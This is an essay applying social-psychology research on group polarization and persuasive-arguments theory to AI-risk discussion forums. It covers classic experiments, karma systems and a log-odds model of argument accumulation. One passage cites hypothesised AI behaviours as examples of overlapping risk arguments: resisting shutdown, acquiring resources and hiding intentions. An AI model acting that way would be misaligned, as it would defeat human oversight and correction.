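# Persuasive-arguments theory and the balance of arguments about AI risk on AI safety forums

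## What group polarization is and why AI safety forums raise it

Group polarization occurs when a group's average opinion shifts, after discussion, further in the direction it already leaned. Social psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly with small groups of students. According to persuasive-arguments theory, one leading explanation, members change their minds because they hear arguments they had not thought of, most of which favour the side the group already prefers.

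According to persuasive-arguments theory, a person can weigh each argument on its merits and still end up with a one-sided view if most of the arguments she hears come from one side. If this happens to careful people in practice, it matters for the internet forums where people discuss the dangers of advanced AI, chiefly LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. Members of these forums value argument highly, and many of them think an AI catastrophe is fairly likely. If most of the arguments they see favour high risk, they could raise their estimates by reasoning alone, whether or not the danger is that large.

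### From the risky shift to group polarization

Research on group polarization began with Stoner's 1961 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Stoner asked people to advise fictional characters who faced a risky choice. Participants decided alone, then met in groups that had to reach a consensus. The groups advised more risk than their members had advised on their own, an effect psychologists named the "risky shift". The result was unexpected because earlier studies had found that groups settle near the average of their members' opinions (Gould and Walker, 2019, *Group Polarization*).

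Psychologists call items of this kind choice dilemmas. In a well-known one, an electrical engineer with a wife and child has a secure job at a large company, with modest pay and a good pension. A small new firm offers him higher pay and perhaps a share of the ownership, but it may fail. The participant marks the lowest chance of the firm's success at which the engineer should accept: 1 in 10, 3 in 10, 5 in 10, 7 in 10, 9 in 10, or not at all. Marking a lower chance means recommending more risk, so a group whose average answer falls after discussion has made a risky shift.

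Participants answer a choice dilemma with advice rather than a forecast. In *Discussion arguments, information about others' responses, and risky shift*, Myers, Wong and Murdoch (1971) put the word "if" before each alternative so that participants would name the odds they would accept, not guess the actual odds. A forum member who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% is making a forecast, so results from choice dilemmas apply to her only if discussion moves forecasts in much the same way as advice. A smaller body of work studies forecasts directly. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization*, a 1988 summary of eleven experiments conducted mostly in West Germany, covers probability estimates as well as the acceptance of risk.

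Participants in Wallach, Kogan and Bem's *Group Influence on Individual Risk Taking* (1962) seem to have changed their minds rather than only gone along with the group. After discussing twelve dilemmas, they gave private decisions as well as a group decision. The private decisions had moved toward risk as much as the group decisions had, and the change was still there two to six weeks later, which would be unlikely if participants had only been polite. People who had no discussion did not shift over time.

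Some dilemmas move groups toward caution. Myers and colleagues gave students three dilemmas on which people usually start out favoring risk and three on which they usually start out favoring caution. In one condition, ten small groups shared their answers and then discussed each dilemma for up to three minutes. On the risky dilemmas, the average answer fell from 3.41 to 3.06 chances in ten, toward more risk. On the cautious ones, it rose from 7.49 to 7.68, toward more caution. The shifts were small, and earlier groups had shifted further on the same dilemmas, but the direction depended on where the group began. Stoner also studied this in his doctoral thesis, *The effect of general values on cautious and risky shifts in group decisions*.

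The name "risky shift" no longer fit the findings, so researchers replaced it with "group polarization". They also began to study other subjects. Moscovici and Zavalloni found in 1969 that discussion strengthened French students' favourable attitudes toward de Gaulle and their unfavourable attitudes toward Americans. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, cite that study and count more than 200 studies of group polarization in total, in laboratories and in the field. They add that the effect depends on all members of the group leaning the same way at the start.

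Gabbay (2019), in *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment*, adds that the effect typically appears on questions of judgement rather than on questions such as mathematics problems, where someone can demonstrate the right answer. The size of the danger from advanced AI is currently a question of judgement. But like-minded groups do not always polarize. Gabbay describes an experiment in which 198 groups of three discussed bets on American football, with all members of a group having picked the same side. Among the groups that agreed on a stake, those backing the favourite tended to raise their bets after discussion, but those backing the underdog did not.

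### One group moving, or two camps parting

In group polarization, a single group moves toward one pole, and its members may well end up closer together. This differs from the ordinary political sense of polarization, in which a population splits into two camps that move apart. Suppose five people rate a policy from 1 (strongly oppose) to 9 (strongly favour), and their ratings are 6, 6, 7, 8 and 8. After discussion, all five settle on 8. The group has polarized because its average rose from 7 to 8, even though its members now agree.

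Both things can happen at once. In a study by Myers and Bishop (1970), people discussed race with others who shared their attitudes, and the gap between high-prejudice and low-prejudice groups widened. Similarly, members of AI safety forums might drift toward high estimates of AI risk while sceptics, talking mostly to other sceptics, drift toward low ones. But the question about the forums is how their own members' views move, which is a separate matter from whether sceptics move the other way.

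The term also doesn't imply that the group has gone wrong. Polarization is neutral in itself, as Gould and Walker note, and can contribute to an anti-slavery movement as well as a terrorist one.

### Why the average might move

Persuasive-arguments theory starts from an argument pool, which is all the arguments for and against a position that members of a group could bring up. Each member knows some of these arguments, and her opinion reflects the balance of the ones she knows. In discussion people tend to voice the arguments that favour their own view, as Brauer and colleagues explain, so a member of a like-minded group hears mostly new support for what she already believed. The theory gives the main role to partially shared arguments, which some members know and others do not, because an argument that everybody knows gives nobody new support. How far an argument moves a listener depends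 on its novelty, meaning how unlikely she is to have considered it already, and its validity, which in this literature means how sound people judge it to be, not whether it is logically valid.

Under social comparison, the rival explanation, people can shift without hearing any arguments, because they learn where others stand and want to compare well with them. Gould and Walker describe two versions. In one, people soften their opinions at first because they misjudge what the others think, and stop softening them once they find out. In the other, people want to stand out in the direction the group admires, so a mild common preference leads them to try to outdo one another. A forum member who learns that several respected researchers put the risk at 50%, and moves from 20% to 35% without reading their reasons, might be doing either. She might also be treating their estimates as evidence, which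 is sensible if they are well informed, and an observer would find it hard to distinguish this from social comparison.

For a like-minded group, the two explanations usually predict the same shift. They predict different shifts when a group contains two camps of similar size, as Vinokur and Burnstein point out in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*. Experimenters have also tried to separate the explanations by letting people exchange only arguments or only positions. Brauer and colleagues judged in 1995 that both explanations had abundant support. Their own experiments suggested that repeatedly stating an opinion also makes the speaker's view more extreme. Someone who posts often on a forum could therefore become more extreme without learning anything from other members.

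Selection changes a group's average opinion through who joins, speaks or leaves, without anyone changing their mind. If five forum members put the risk at 10% and five put it at 50%, the average is 30%. If two of the members at 10% then leave, it rises to 35%. Laboratory studies rarely have this problem because the experimenter assembles each group and measures the same people before and after discussion. A forum has no fixed membership, so a survey of whoever is present this year cannot show whether the average moved through persuasion or turnover.

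### The forums

LessWrong grew out of a group blog about bias and belief. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very influential writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, founded it in 2009 as a community for people who want to reason better. Anyone can open an account and write on almost any subject. Moderators feature about three posts a week and email them to a list that had more than 30,000 subscribers in January 2025.

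The AI Alignment Forum, which the same team opened in 2018, is much narrower. It serves researchers who work on alignment, the problem of making powerful AI systems act according to human values. According to its administrators' 2021 FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, between 50 and 100 members could post without review and promote other people's work to the forum. Everybody else could submit work for review or publish on LessWrong and hope that a member promoted it. Working on alignment professionally does not guarantee membership, which is usually offered after several members are excited by a person's work. In a discussion titled *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, an administrator confirmed that the team mostly invites people and accepts almost no applications. Everything on the Alignment Forum also appears automatically on LessWrong, though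 the two keep separate reputation scores, according to *Welcome and FAQ*.

These rules can favor people who already worry about AI risk. The administrators vet for quality, and the rules don't mention opinions about risk. But the administrators built the forum mainly because they thought powerful AI with the wrong aims might be the worst danger civilization has yet faced. People who find that idea silly are unlikely to spend years producing the work that earns an invitation. So members probably share a leaning before any discussion takes place, which is the condition group polarization requires.

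The Effective Altruism Forum covers a broader range of topics, and posts about AI compete for attention with posts about global health, animal welfare and other causes. It is a community blog and forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. It opened in 2014, and the Centre for Effective Altruism supports it, according to the forum's *Effective Altruism Forum* entry. Authors can publish the same post there and on LessWrong, so arguments spread easily between the two.

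Readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. The front pages favour recent posts with high karma, so votes affect how long a post stays prominent. Authors collect karma from the votes on their work, and this karma gives their own votes more weight. According to LessWrong's *Vote strength* page, an ordinary vote counts for one point, or two from a voter with at least 1,000 karma. A "strong" vote counts for one point from a newcomer, 6 points at 1,000 karma, 9 at 10,000 and 16 at 500,000. One strong vote from a member with 10,000 karma can cancel the ordinary votes of nine newcomers. The EA Forum's *Vote strength* page has the same scale.

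*Revisiting the karma system*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that this lets a fairly small number of people influence what is most visible, and makes groupthink worse. Its author had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts and already had a strong vote worth 5 points. The usual reply, correctly, is that voting power grows slowly at high karma. Going from 1,000 karma to 500,000 does not even triple a strong vote. Both sites also let users vote separately on whether they agree with a comment, which doesn't affect karma. The designers evidently wanted karma to reward useful writing, whatever its conclusion. If voters nonetheless give more karma to conclusions they like, counterarguments will become less visible even though nobody has removed them, and members will see a more one-sided set of arguments than the site contains.

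The opinion here is a risk estimate, meaning the probability a person gives to a stated AI catastrophe by a stated date. The estimate depends on both the event and the date. One person can consistently give 5% to "human extinction by 2100" and 30% to "permanent loss of human control by 2100", because these are different events. Group polarization also assumes a neutral point that the group already leans away from, and a probability scale has no obvious one. If 50% is neutral, a group that averages 30% thinks the catastrophe unlikely. But 30% is high compared with the estimates of AI researchers at large, who gave a median of about 5% to outcomes as bad as human extinction in a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues, quoted in the EA Forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* Any claim that forum members have "polarized" therefore has to specify what their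 estimates are being compared with.

### What would have to be true

Persuasive-arguments theory accounts for high risk estimates on these forums only if three claims hold.

1. *The pool is lopsided.* Risk arguments, which conclude that the danger from advanced AI is high, must outnumber or outweigh counterarguments, which conclude that it is lower than claimed or rebut a risk argument. Some forum members complain that this is so, but a complaint is not a measurement. Testing it takes a stated measure of argument asymmetry, the degree to which the pool favours one side, and a plain count of arguments may give a different answer from a count weighted by how many people read them.

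2. *Members shift because of it.* Their estimates must rise after they meet the arguments, and on account of the arguments. A lopsided pool could just as well be a by-product: people who already believe the risk is high join the forum and write down their reasons.

3. *Novelty drives the shift.* An argument should move the members who had not considered it and leave the others roughly where they were. A newcomer working through the archive should then shift a good deal, and a member of ten years' standing very little, however one-sided the forum remains. If veterans' estimates keep climbing while they read familiar arguments, and no new evidence has arrived from outside, the theory has the wrong mechanism.

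## How a lopsided set of arguments moves a reader's estimate

Suppose a woman who has just started reading LessWrong puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5%. In persuasive-arguments theory, her estimate reflects the balance of the arguments she already knows. These are only a sample of the argument pool, which she picked up from news stories and a friend who works in software. As she reads more of the pool's arguments on the forum and accepts some of them, her estimate moves toward the balance of the whole pool.

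A reader's estimate can shift without her joining the discussion. Hale (1984), in *Ambiguity As A Mediator of Choice Shift Processes*, describes a 1967 experiment by Lamm in which participants only listened to a group's discussion from another room, or watched it through a two-way mirror, and still shifted toward risk. They heard the speakers' positions as well as their reasons, so the result does not rule out social comparison as the cause. But it suggests that people who read a forum and never post can shift too.

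*Differentiation without Distancing* (Mäs and Flache, 2013) gives a simple formal version of the theory. Each argument counts as +1 if it favours a position and −1 if it opposes it, and a person's opinion is the average of the arguments she currently has in mind. Someone with six favourable arguments and no opposing ones is at +1, and someone with three of each is at 0. Two people can move each other only if their arguments differ, but they can do so even when they already hold the same opinion. This is how a group can end up more extreme than any of its members were. In older models, where people average one another's opinions, two members who both say 30% stay at 30%.

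The word "pool" can mean two things. In laboratory research it usually means the arguments available in a whole culture. *Understanding Group Polarization with Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Proietti, 2016) lists among the findings of this research that such a pool exists before the discussion and determines which way people lean at first. In that case, a group leans toward risk because most of the available arguments favour risk, and discussion moves each member closer to the view she would hold if she knew them all. "Pool" can also mean the arguments that members of one group could bring up. According to Quillette's *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization* (2019), the pool of any group with an initial leaning will "inevitably be skewed" in that direction. "Inevitably" is too strong, since people can know and repeat arguments they reject. Still, a forum's pool may be lopsided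 because of who joined, and discussion will then move a newcomer toward the balance of that pool, which may differ from the balance of all existing arguments.

### Why some arguments must be new to some members

The theory depends on partially shared arguments. Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein's 1974 paper, *The Effects of Partially Shared Persuasive Arguments on Group-Induced Shifts*, treats group discussion as a kind of problem solving in which members pool what they separately know.

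Proietti describes a fairly standard design for experiments in this tradition. Participants answer a choice dilemma and write down arguments for and against the risky option. The experimenter passes the arguments around, and participants rank them for persuasiveness and novelty, then answer the dilemma again. Proietti reports that sharing arguments was necessary for polarization, and that arguing face to face did not increase it.

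*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) gives an example, based on Burnstein and Vinokur's analysis, of why it matters who knows what. Three people must choose between A and B. Seven arguments favour A and four favour B, all equally convincing. The rows of the table below differ only in which members know which arguments. The last column assumes that the members tell each other everything they know.

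| Before discussion | Each member starts with | Lead for A, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows all eleven arguments | 7 for A, 4 for B | 3, then 3 |
| Each member knows a few from both sides | 3 for A, 2 for B | 1, then 3 |
| Everyone knows the case for B and most of the case for A | 5 for A, 4 for B | 1, then 3 |
| Everyone knows the case for B and little of the case for A | 3 for A, 4 for B | −1, then 3 |

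When everyone already knows all eleven arguments, discussion may make the members more confident, but it gives them little reason to change their preference. The effect of repetition that Brauer and colleagues found is a partial exception, and it was stronger where members took up one another's arguments. In the second and third rows, a weak preference for A becomes a stronger one, which is group polarization. In the last row, the members initially prefer B, and a full exchange would reverse their preference. So whether discussion strengthens or overturns a group's initial leaning depends on how the arguments are spread among its members as well as on how many there are. Stasser and Titus call A the "best" option only in the sense that most of the available information supports it. That information could be incomplete, and A could be the wrong choice.

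Members of real groups do not tell each other everything, and Stasser and Titus tested a situation like the one in the last row. Students in groups of four chose a student body president from three imaginary candidates. Candidate A had eight attractive attributes, and each of his rivals had four. In one condition, with 84 students, each member read a description that gave only two of A's eight attractive attributes and all four of his unattractive ones, but all four of candidate B's attractive attributes and only one of his unattractive ones. Each group could have pieced together A's full record from its members' descriptions, but the groups tended to choose the candidate whom most members had preferred at the start. Tests of what members remembered suggested that discussion had preserved their distorted pictures of the candidates.

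Part of the explanation is probability. Suppose anyone who knows an argument has a 30% chance of mentioning it. A group of four then has a 30% chance of hearing the argument if one member knows it, and a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) if all four do. Well-known arguments therefore come up more often, even though they give members the least new information. People are also more likely to recall arguments for the side they prefer, and feel that they are expected to argue for it.

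This model describes unstructured conversation among people who have to agree on a decision. A forum, by contrast, has an archive, so a patient reader can find an argument that only one person ever made. But most readers will probably see the popular arguments first, and those are unfamiliar mainly to newcomers.

### A formula and an example

Let *p* be a reader's risk estimate. Her odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and her log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. An estimate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19 and log-odds of about −2.94. An estimate of 50% means log-odds of 0. A simple way to represent the effect of arguments is to add them up on this scale:

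**new log-odds = old log-odds + sum of the weights of newly accepted arguments**

Risk arguments have positive weights and counterarguments have negative ones. This weighting is an illustration, not Vinokur and Burnstein's own equation, but it has the advantage of agreeing with Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, if the arguments are independent.

Each weight in the formula is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) use to measure an argument's strength in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*. For a claim C and an argument A, the ratio is P(A | C) / P(A | not C), the probability of the argument if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A weight of 0.2 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.22, so the evidence the argument cites is about 1.22 times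 as likely if a catastrophe is coming as it is if none is. That is weak evidence, and a sensible person could easily accept it without feeling that much had changed.

Now suppose the reader at 5% meets ten arguments that are new to her, eight risk arguments and two counterarguments. She accepts all ten, and each has a small weight of 0.2 in its own direction. The risk arguments add 1.6 and the counterarguments subtract 0.4, for a net change of 1.2. Her log-odds rise from −2.94 to −1.74, which triples her estimate to about 15%.

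If she already knew six of the eight risk arguments, her 5% estimate already includes them, and they should not count again. Only two risk arguments and two counterarguments are new to her. They cancel out, so she stays at 5%, even though she has read the same ten posts and eight of them argue for high risk.

Giving every argument the same weight simplifies the arithmetic but leaves out the fact that some arguments are stronger than others. If each of the two counterarguments had a weight of 0.8, together they would cancel all eight risk arguments, and the reader's estimate would stay at 5% even though the risk arguments outnumber the counterarguments four to one.

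Adding the weights is also a choice, and it gives different results from the averaging that Mäs and Flache use. Suppose someone knows three arguments for a position and one against, then learns three more for it and one more against. The average of her arguments is 0.5 both before and after, so an averaging model predicts no change in her opinion. The sum rises from 2 to 4, so an adding model predicts that she becomes more extreme. In *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, Hinsz and Davis (1984) found that the number of arguments and their persuasiveness both had significant effects, and concluded that a weighted-average version of the theory was incomplete because it left out the effect of number. This favours something like adding, but it doesn't show that people add in log-odds.

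### Reasonable steps and different results

The reader who went from 5% to 15% did nothing obviously wrong. She gave each argument a modest weight and changed her estimate accordingly. But suppose a second reader also starts at 5%, follows the same rule and spends his time on a forum for sceptics. He meets two risk arguments and eight counterarguments, all different from the ones she met and each with a weight of 0.2. His log-odds fall by 1.2, and he ends at about 1.6%. Her estimate is now more than nine times his, although they began with the same estimate and reasoned in the same way.

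If the two of them then tell each other everything they have learned, each will have seen ten new arguments on each side, and both will return to 5%. The order of the arguments makes no difference, because the sum is the same in any order. A one-sided sample therefore misleads a reader permanently only if she never sees the rest of the pool, either because she stops early or because the rest never reaches her.

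Something similar happened in Vinokur and Burnstein's later experiments, in which 455 undergraduates discussed topics in groups split into two opposing camps of similar size. According to *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, the camps moved much closer together, and the usual shift of the whole group toward one pole was small by comparison. The camps converged less when the topic was popular. The theory predicts this if people have already heard most of the other side's arguments on popular topics.

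Proietti makes a similar point without numbers, by treating a debate as a network in which arguments support or attack one another. In one example, two people each know a different argument against a claim. After they talk, each knows both arguments and has become more opposed to the claim, by what Proietti calls a rational update. If a third person joins with an argument in favour, all three end up knowing two arguments against and one for, which is much closer to a tie.

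The woman's 15% may not be too high. If four out of five sound arguments about AI favour high risk, her sample was the representative one. Neither reader can tell from the arguments alone how their sample compares with all the arguments that exist.

Under the formula, the woman's estimate also keeps moving until she has met every argument in the pool. Suppose she meets forty new arguments in all, still four to one in favour of high risk and still worth 0.2 each. The net change is then 4.8, and her estimate rises to about 86%. It would be odd for anyone to become that confident from forty weak arguments, mainly because forty arguments about one question are almost never independent.

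### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Three common arguments for AI risk are that a powerful AI would resist being switched off, that it would try to acquire money and computing power, and that it would hide its intentions until it was strong enough to act on them. All three depend on the assumption that the AI pursues some long-term goal of its own, so a reader who accepts the first has already accepted a large part of the other two. If she gives each argument full weight, she counts the shared assumption three times.

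The correct weight for a second argument is the logarithm of P(A₂ | A₁, C) / P(A₂ | A₁, not C), which measures how much it adds once the reader has taken the first into account. If it only restates the first, the ratio is 1 and the weight is 0. In the example with ten arguments, suppose the eight risk arguments overlap enough to count as only four independent ones. They then add 0.8 instead of 1.6. After subtracting 0.4 for the two counterarguments, the reader ends at about 7%, instead of the 15% she would reach by treating all eight as independent. Counterarguments can overlap too, so correcting for overlap does not always lower the estimate. But a side that has written far more than the other probably has more overlap to correct for.

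Repetition is the extreme case. A reader who meets the same argument in five essays with different titles and examples might count it as five arguments and go from 5% to almost 13%, when she should have stopped at 6%. Forgetting can have the same effect more slowly. Mäs and Flache assume in their main model that people can keep only a limited number of arguments in mind, so each new one pushes out an old one. But a reader may well forget an argument and keep the estimate it gave her. If she comes across it again two years later, it may seem new, and she may count it a second time.

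Labelling an argument as for or against shows little about its weight. Assaad and colleagues give the example of someone who says a book is in the library and is told that it isn't, because the moon is made of cheese. The reply is meant as a counterargument, but no sensible person would change their mind because of it. The formula includes only arguments the reader accepts, so a very lopsided pool will not change the estimate of someone who thinks the larger side is mostly wrong. If our reader rejects four of the eight risk arguments and accepts everything else, she ends at 7%, the same estimate she would reach if all eight were sound but overlapped, so an observer who saw only her estimates before and after could not tell which had happened.

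People also tend to look harder for flaws in arguments they dislike, and Proietti adds this to the three-person example. After the exchange, all three know the same arguments, but one of the people who began opposed to the claim examines the new argument for it closely and finds an objection. The person who began in favour does the same to the arguments against. Their views can then move apart again, even though it is reasonable to look for flaws in a surprising argument. In the formula, the weights now depend partly on where the reader started, and the order in which she meets the arguments may also matter.

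A rebuttal of a risk argument takes away weight that the reader had already added, even if it gives no independent reason to think that AI is safe. Suppose the woman at 15% reads a convincing objection to an assumption behind four of the eight risk arguments, which she had been treating as independent. She should subtract the 0.8 that those four contributed, which takes her back to about 7%. That rebuttal has four times the effect of an ordinary counterargument in the example, but a simple tally of posts for and against would count it once. Proietti likewise calls it simplistic to sort arguments into "pro" and "contra", because an argument's effect depends on what it supports or undermines elsewhere in the network.

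Finally, the formula assumes that the reader never considers why she is seeing these particular arguments. If she knows that a forum's members mostly write about reasons for concern, she would expect to find eight risk arguments out of ten there whether the danger was large or small. She can then discount the imbalance while still judging each argument on its content.

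## Laboratory tests of arguments against social comparison

In an ordinary discussion, someone who gives a reason for taking a risk also reveals that she probably favours taking it. Her listeners learn both an argument and her position, and either could change their views. Persuasive-arguments theory is right only if the arguments cause most of the change. If the positions cause most of it, a forum could raise its members' estimates of AI risk without giving them any new reasons, and the balance of arguments on the forum would matter much less. From about 1970, psychologists tried to separate the two effects by giving people arguments without positions or positions without arguments.

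### Arguments without positions

The experiment by Myers and colleagues had three conditions, each with 46 students in ten groups. In one, the groups shared their answers and then discussed them. In another, they went round the table stating their answers and then reconsidered them without discussion. In the third, they discussed the arguments on each dilemma for up to three minutes but were told not to reveal their answers. The table gives the average shifts, in chances out of ten.

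| What the groups did | Toward risk, on risky dilemmas | Toward caution, on cautious dilemmas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated positions only | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Discussed arguments only | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.53 |

All three totals were statistically significant, so students shifted after hearing only positions and after hearing only arguments. The groups that discussed only arguments shifted most, though they should have shifted least if positions were responsible. But none of the differences between conditions was significant, and with only ten groups per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. It is also odd, on either theory, that students who heard both arguments and positions seem to have shifted less than those who heard only arguments. Myers and colleagues suggest that stating an answer in public may have made people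 reluctant to change it.

It is hard to keep positions out of a discussion because listeners can infer them from people's arguments, so the experimenters checked by asking students to guess one another's original answers. Students who had heard the answers were off by 0.84 chances in ten on average, and students who had heard only arguments were off by 2.11. The second error was only slightly smaller than the average of 2.39 that the experimenters found when they compared students' answers with guesses that people in other groups had made about their own partners.

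The students who heard only arguments also revised their estimates of their peers' views. Before the discussion, they guessed that the average student would want 4.30 chances in ten of success on the risky dilemmas, compared with 3.27 for themselves. Afterwards they guessed 3.64. They had correctly inferred that other students were bolder than they had supposed. A defender of social comparison can say that this discovery caused the shift in the students' own choices, and Myers and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their data whether it was a cause, a by-product or a result.

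Another of their findings is harder to explain by social comparison. If people shift because they discover they are less far ahead of the others than they thought, those who had thought themselves furthest ahead should shift most. But after the experimenters controlled for each student's starting position, how far ahead students had thought they were was almost unrelated to how much they shifted (correlations of 0.08 to 0.12).

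Myers and colleagues also found that students with higher college entrance scores started out further in the direction that people usually favour on these dilemmas, with a correlation of 0.40 among 115 students. On the persuasive-arguments account, these students had already thought of more of the arguments on their own. This evidence is indirect, as they acknowledge, because test scores correlate with many other things.

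### Burnstein and Vinokur against Sanders and Baron

Supporters of social comparison relied heavily on the gap between people's own answers and the answers they expect from others. They also pointed out that people admire choices more extreme than their own. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do* describes two experiments, with 122 women students in total, that explain both facts differently. In one, the women's own choices were more extreme than those they predicted for others because they felt surer of their own. The other suggested that people admire an extreme choice because it implies that whoever made it had persuasive reasons. If so, some of what looks like a wish to match admired people is respect for their presumed arguments.

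By 1977, Burnstein and Vinokur held that several of their own studies showed that persuasive arguments could adequately explain polarization without social comparison. Sanders and Baron disagreed that year in *Is social comparison irrelevant for producing choice shifts?* They thought both processes were at work, "with persuasive arguments facilitating the shifts motivated by social comparison". Roughly, a person already wants to move toward the position her group admires, and the arguments make that easier.

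Burnstein and Vinokur (1977), in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, replied that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to shift their positions. It is unnecessary if people shift after hearing arguments when they cannot tell where others stand, and insufficient if they can learn where others stand without shifting. The experiment by Myers and colleagues nearly establishes that comparison is unnecessary. But it also seems to suggest that comparison is sufficient, because the groups that only stated positions shifted slightly.

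Persuasive-arguments theorists answer that a student who hears three others say "3 in 10" wonders why they chose it and thinks of some reasons herself. This is plausible, and it predicts that people who learn others' answers but are too busy to think about them will not shift. Without a test of that prediction, however, this answer makes the theory very hard to refute, because its defenders can attribute any shift without spoken arguments to silent ones. Burnstein and Vinokur speculated at the end of their reply about extending the theory to settings where arguments are scarce, which suggests that they also saw some difficulty there.

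Later reviewers mostly kept both explanations. Macmillan's *Group Decision Making*, a textbook chapter, says that both theories "have stood the test of time", citing Isenberg's 1986 review of the research. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* reports that its eleven experiments gave somewhat more support to persuasive arguments. Neither conclusion shows that forum members change their views only because of the arguments they read.

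### Shifting without a group

A more direct test of whether people can shift by reasoning alone is to remove the group. In *Information weighting, familiarization, and the risky shift*, Knowles (1976) had 160 people work either alone or in groups of five. Some of them developed arguments about six choice dilemmas, but only arguments that the risky option would turn out well. The others did tasks unrelated to risk.

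People who had developed arguments for risk shifted toward risk (p < 0.025). When the balance of arguments was the same, there was no detectable difference in shift between people who worked alone and those who worked in groups.

This is about as close as the early experiments come to showing a shift by reasoning alone. A person working by herself has no group to impress and does not learn where anyone else stands, so social comparison cannot easily explain why her position shifts. In earlier experiments, people who studied the dilemmas alone had generally not shifted. Knowles explains this by suggesting that groups may be better than individuals at coming up with arguments for the side their culture favours. The group would then matter because it collects arguments, and a person who got the same arguments in some other way, such as from a forum's archive, would shift too.

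This experiment has limitations. Knowles told people to argue for risk, and some may have guessed that he expected them to become bolder. They also produced the arguments themselves, so part of the shift could come from repeatedly expressing a view, which Brauer and colleagues later found can make a speaker more extreme. No one developed arguments for caution, so the experiment doesn't show that such arguments would have moved people the other way.

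Still, a forum member who spends a month writing about the ways AI could go wrong is doing much the same task as Knowles's participants. She might finish with a higher risk estimate even if she had read nothing by anyone else, and even if she would have found equally good arguments for the other side by spending the month looking for them.

### Groups with two camps

The evenly split groups in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* test the two theories better than like-minded groups do, because the theories make opposite predictions about them. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts that the gap between the two sides will shrink. Social comparison theory, as Vinokur and Burnstein interpret it, predicts that the gap will grow, because members compare themselves with their own side and move further in its direction.

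The camps converged, which is evidence against this version of social comparison. But other kinds of social influence could produce the same result. A student who wanted to get along with everyone in the room would also move toward the other camp, and so would one who took the other camp's confidence as a sign that he had missed something. The camps converged less on popular topics, though, and this favors the persuasive-arguments explanation because a wish to get along gives no obvious reason for the difference.

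### When only the minority moves

A group's average can become more extreme even if most of its members don't shift. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude (1973), in *Group-Induced Extremization*, proposed that much of group polarization consists of a few dissenters moving toward the majority.

They give the example of four people whose answers on a scale from −5 to +5 are +5, +2, +1 and −2, an average of 1.5. After discussion, the dissenter moves from −2 to 0 and the others don't change their answers. The average rises to 2.0, so by the usual measure the group has polarized. But its members have become less extreme on average, because their average distance from the neutral point has fallen from 2.5 to 2.0.

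The same thing could happen on a forum. Suppose eight members put the risk at 40% and two put it at 5%, for an average of 33%. If the two sceptics adopt the majority's estimate, the average rises to 40%, but no one has gone above 40%. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts that members of the majority will raise their estimates too.

Lamm and colleagues reviewed ten published studies and concluded that groups became more extreme only when most members started on the same side. Nearly all of these studies also required the group to reach a consensus, which puts particular pressure on anyone who disagrees. Supporting evidence comes from a 1970 experiment by Vidmar, which Myers and colleagues cite, in which the people who were most cautious about a given dilemma at the start shifted most toward risk.

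One study in the review, Myers and Bishop (1971), did find that individuals became more extreme. It used only topics on which participants already leaned clearly to one side, and did not ask for a consensus. On average, 76% of the arguments favoured the side that was already dominant, and groups with a higher percentage tended to polarize more. Lamm and colleagues accepted this as evidence that arguments can move members of the majority too, though they wanted to see it replicated.

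Three other experiments found no such change in individuals, but they were not limited to topics with a clear initial leaning. Persuasive-arguments theory predicts individual shifts mainly when most of a group leans the same way. Myers and Bishop's study is therefore the more relevant test for a forum whose members already share a view, although it is only one experiment.

The minority-change explanation is partly compatible with persuasive-arguments theory. Lamm and colleagues suggest that dissenters might move because they hear more arguments from the majority and because they feel pressure to conform. If the first reason is the main one, arguments still cause the shift, but in fewer people than the average suggests. The pressure may be weaker on a forum than in the laboratory, because a forum usually doesn't ask its members to agree on anything. An unpopular member can also leave, which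 a student in the middle of an experiment is unlikely to do.

### Majorities and unequal influence

Some explanations of polarization don't require an imbalance of arguments. According to *Effect of Group Means on the Probability of Consensus* (2014), researchers who simulated group decisions in the 1970s suggested that polarization resulted mainly from majority rule. In *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, Friedkin (1999) argues that shifts arise wherever some members have more influence than others. If the most influential member starts above the group's initial average, the group will tend to end above that average.

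Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, offer a more specific account, which they tested with groups of three betting on American football. Their idea is that people decide how much to bet but talk about how likely a team is to win, and that equal differences in bets do not correspond to equal differences in probability. If *p* is the probability a person gives to winning the bet, and α measures her dislike of risk, her best bet is approximately

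**bet = (2*p* − 1) / (8α*p*(1 − *p*))**

Suppose three people want to bet $2, $7 and $12. With α at 0.067, the value Gabbay and colleagues use to draw their curve, these bets correspond to probabilities of about 63%, 80% and 87%. The middle bettor is equally far from the other two in dollars, but in probability she is 17 points from the cautious bettor and only 7 from the bold one. She therefore finds it easier to agree with the bold bettor. If those two settle halfway between their bets, at $9.50, and the cautious bettor goes along with them, the group's bet ends up well above its original average of $7.

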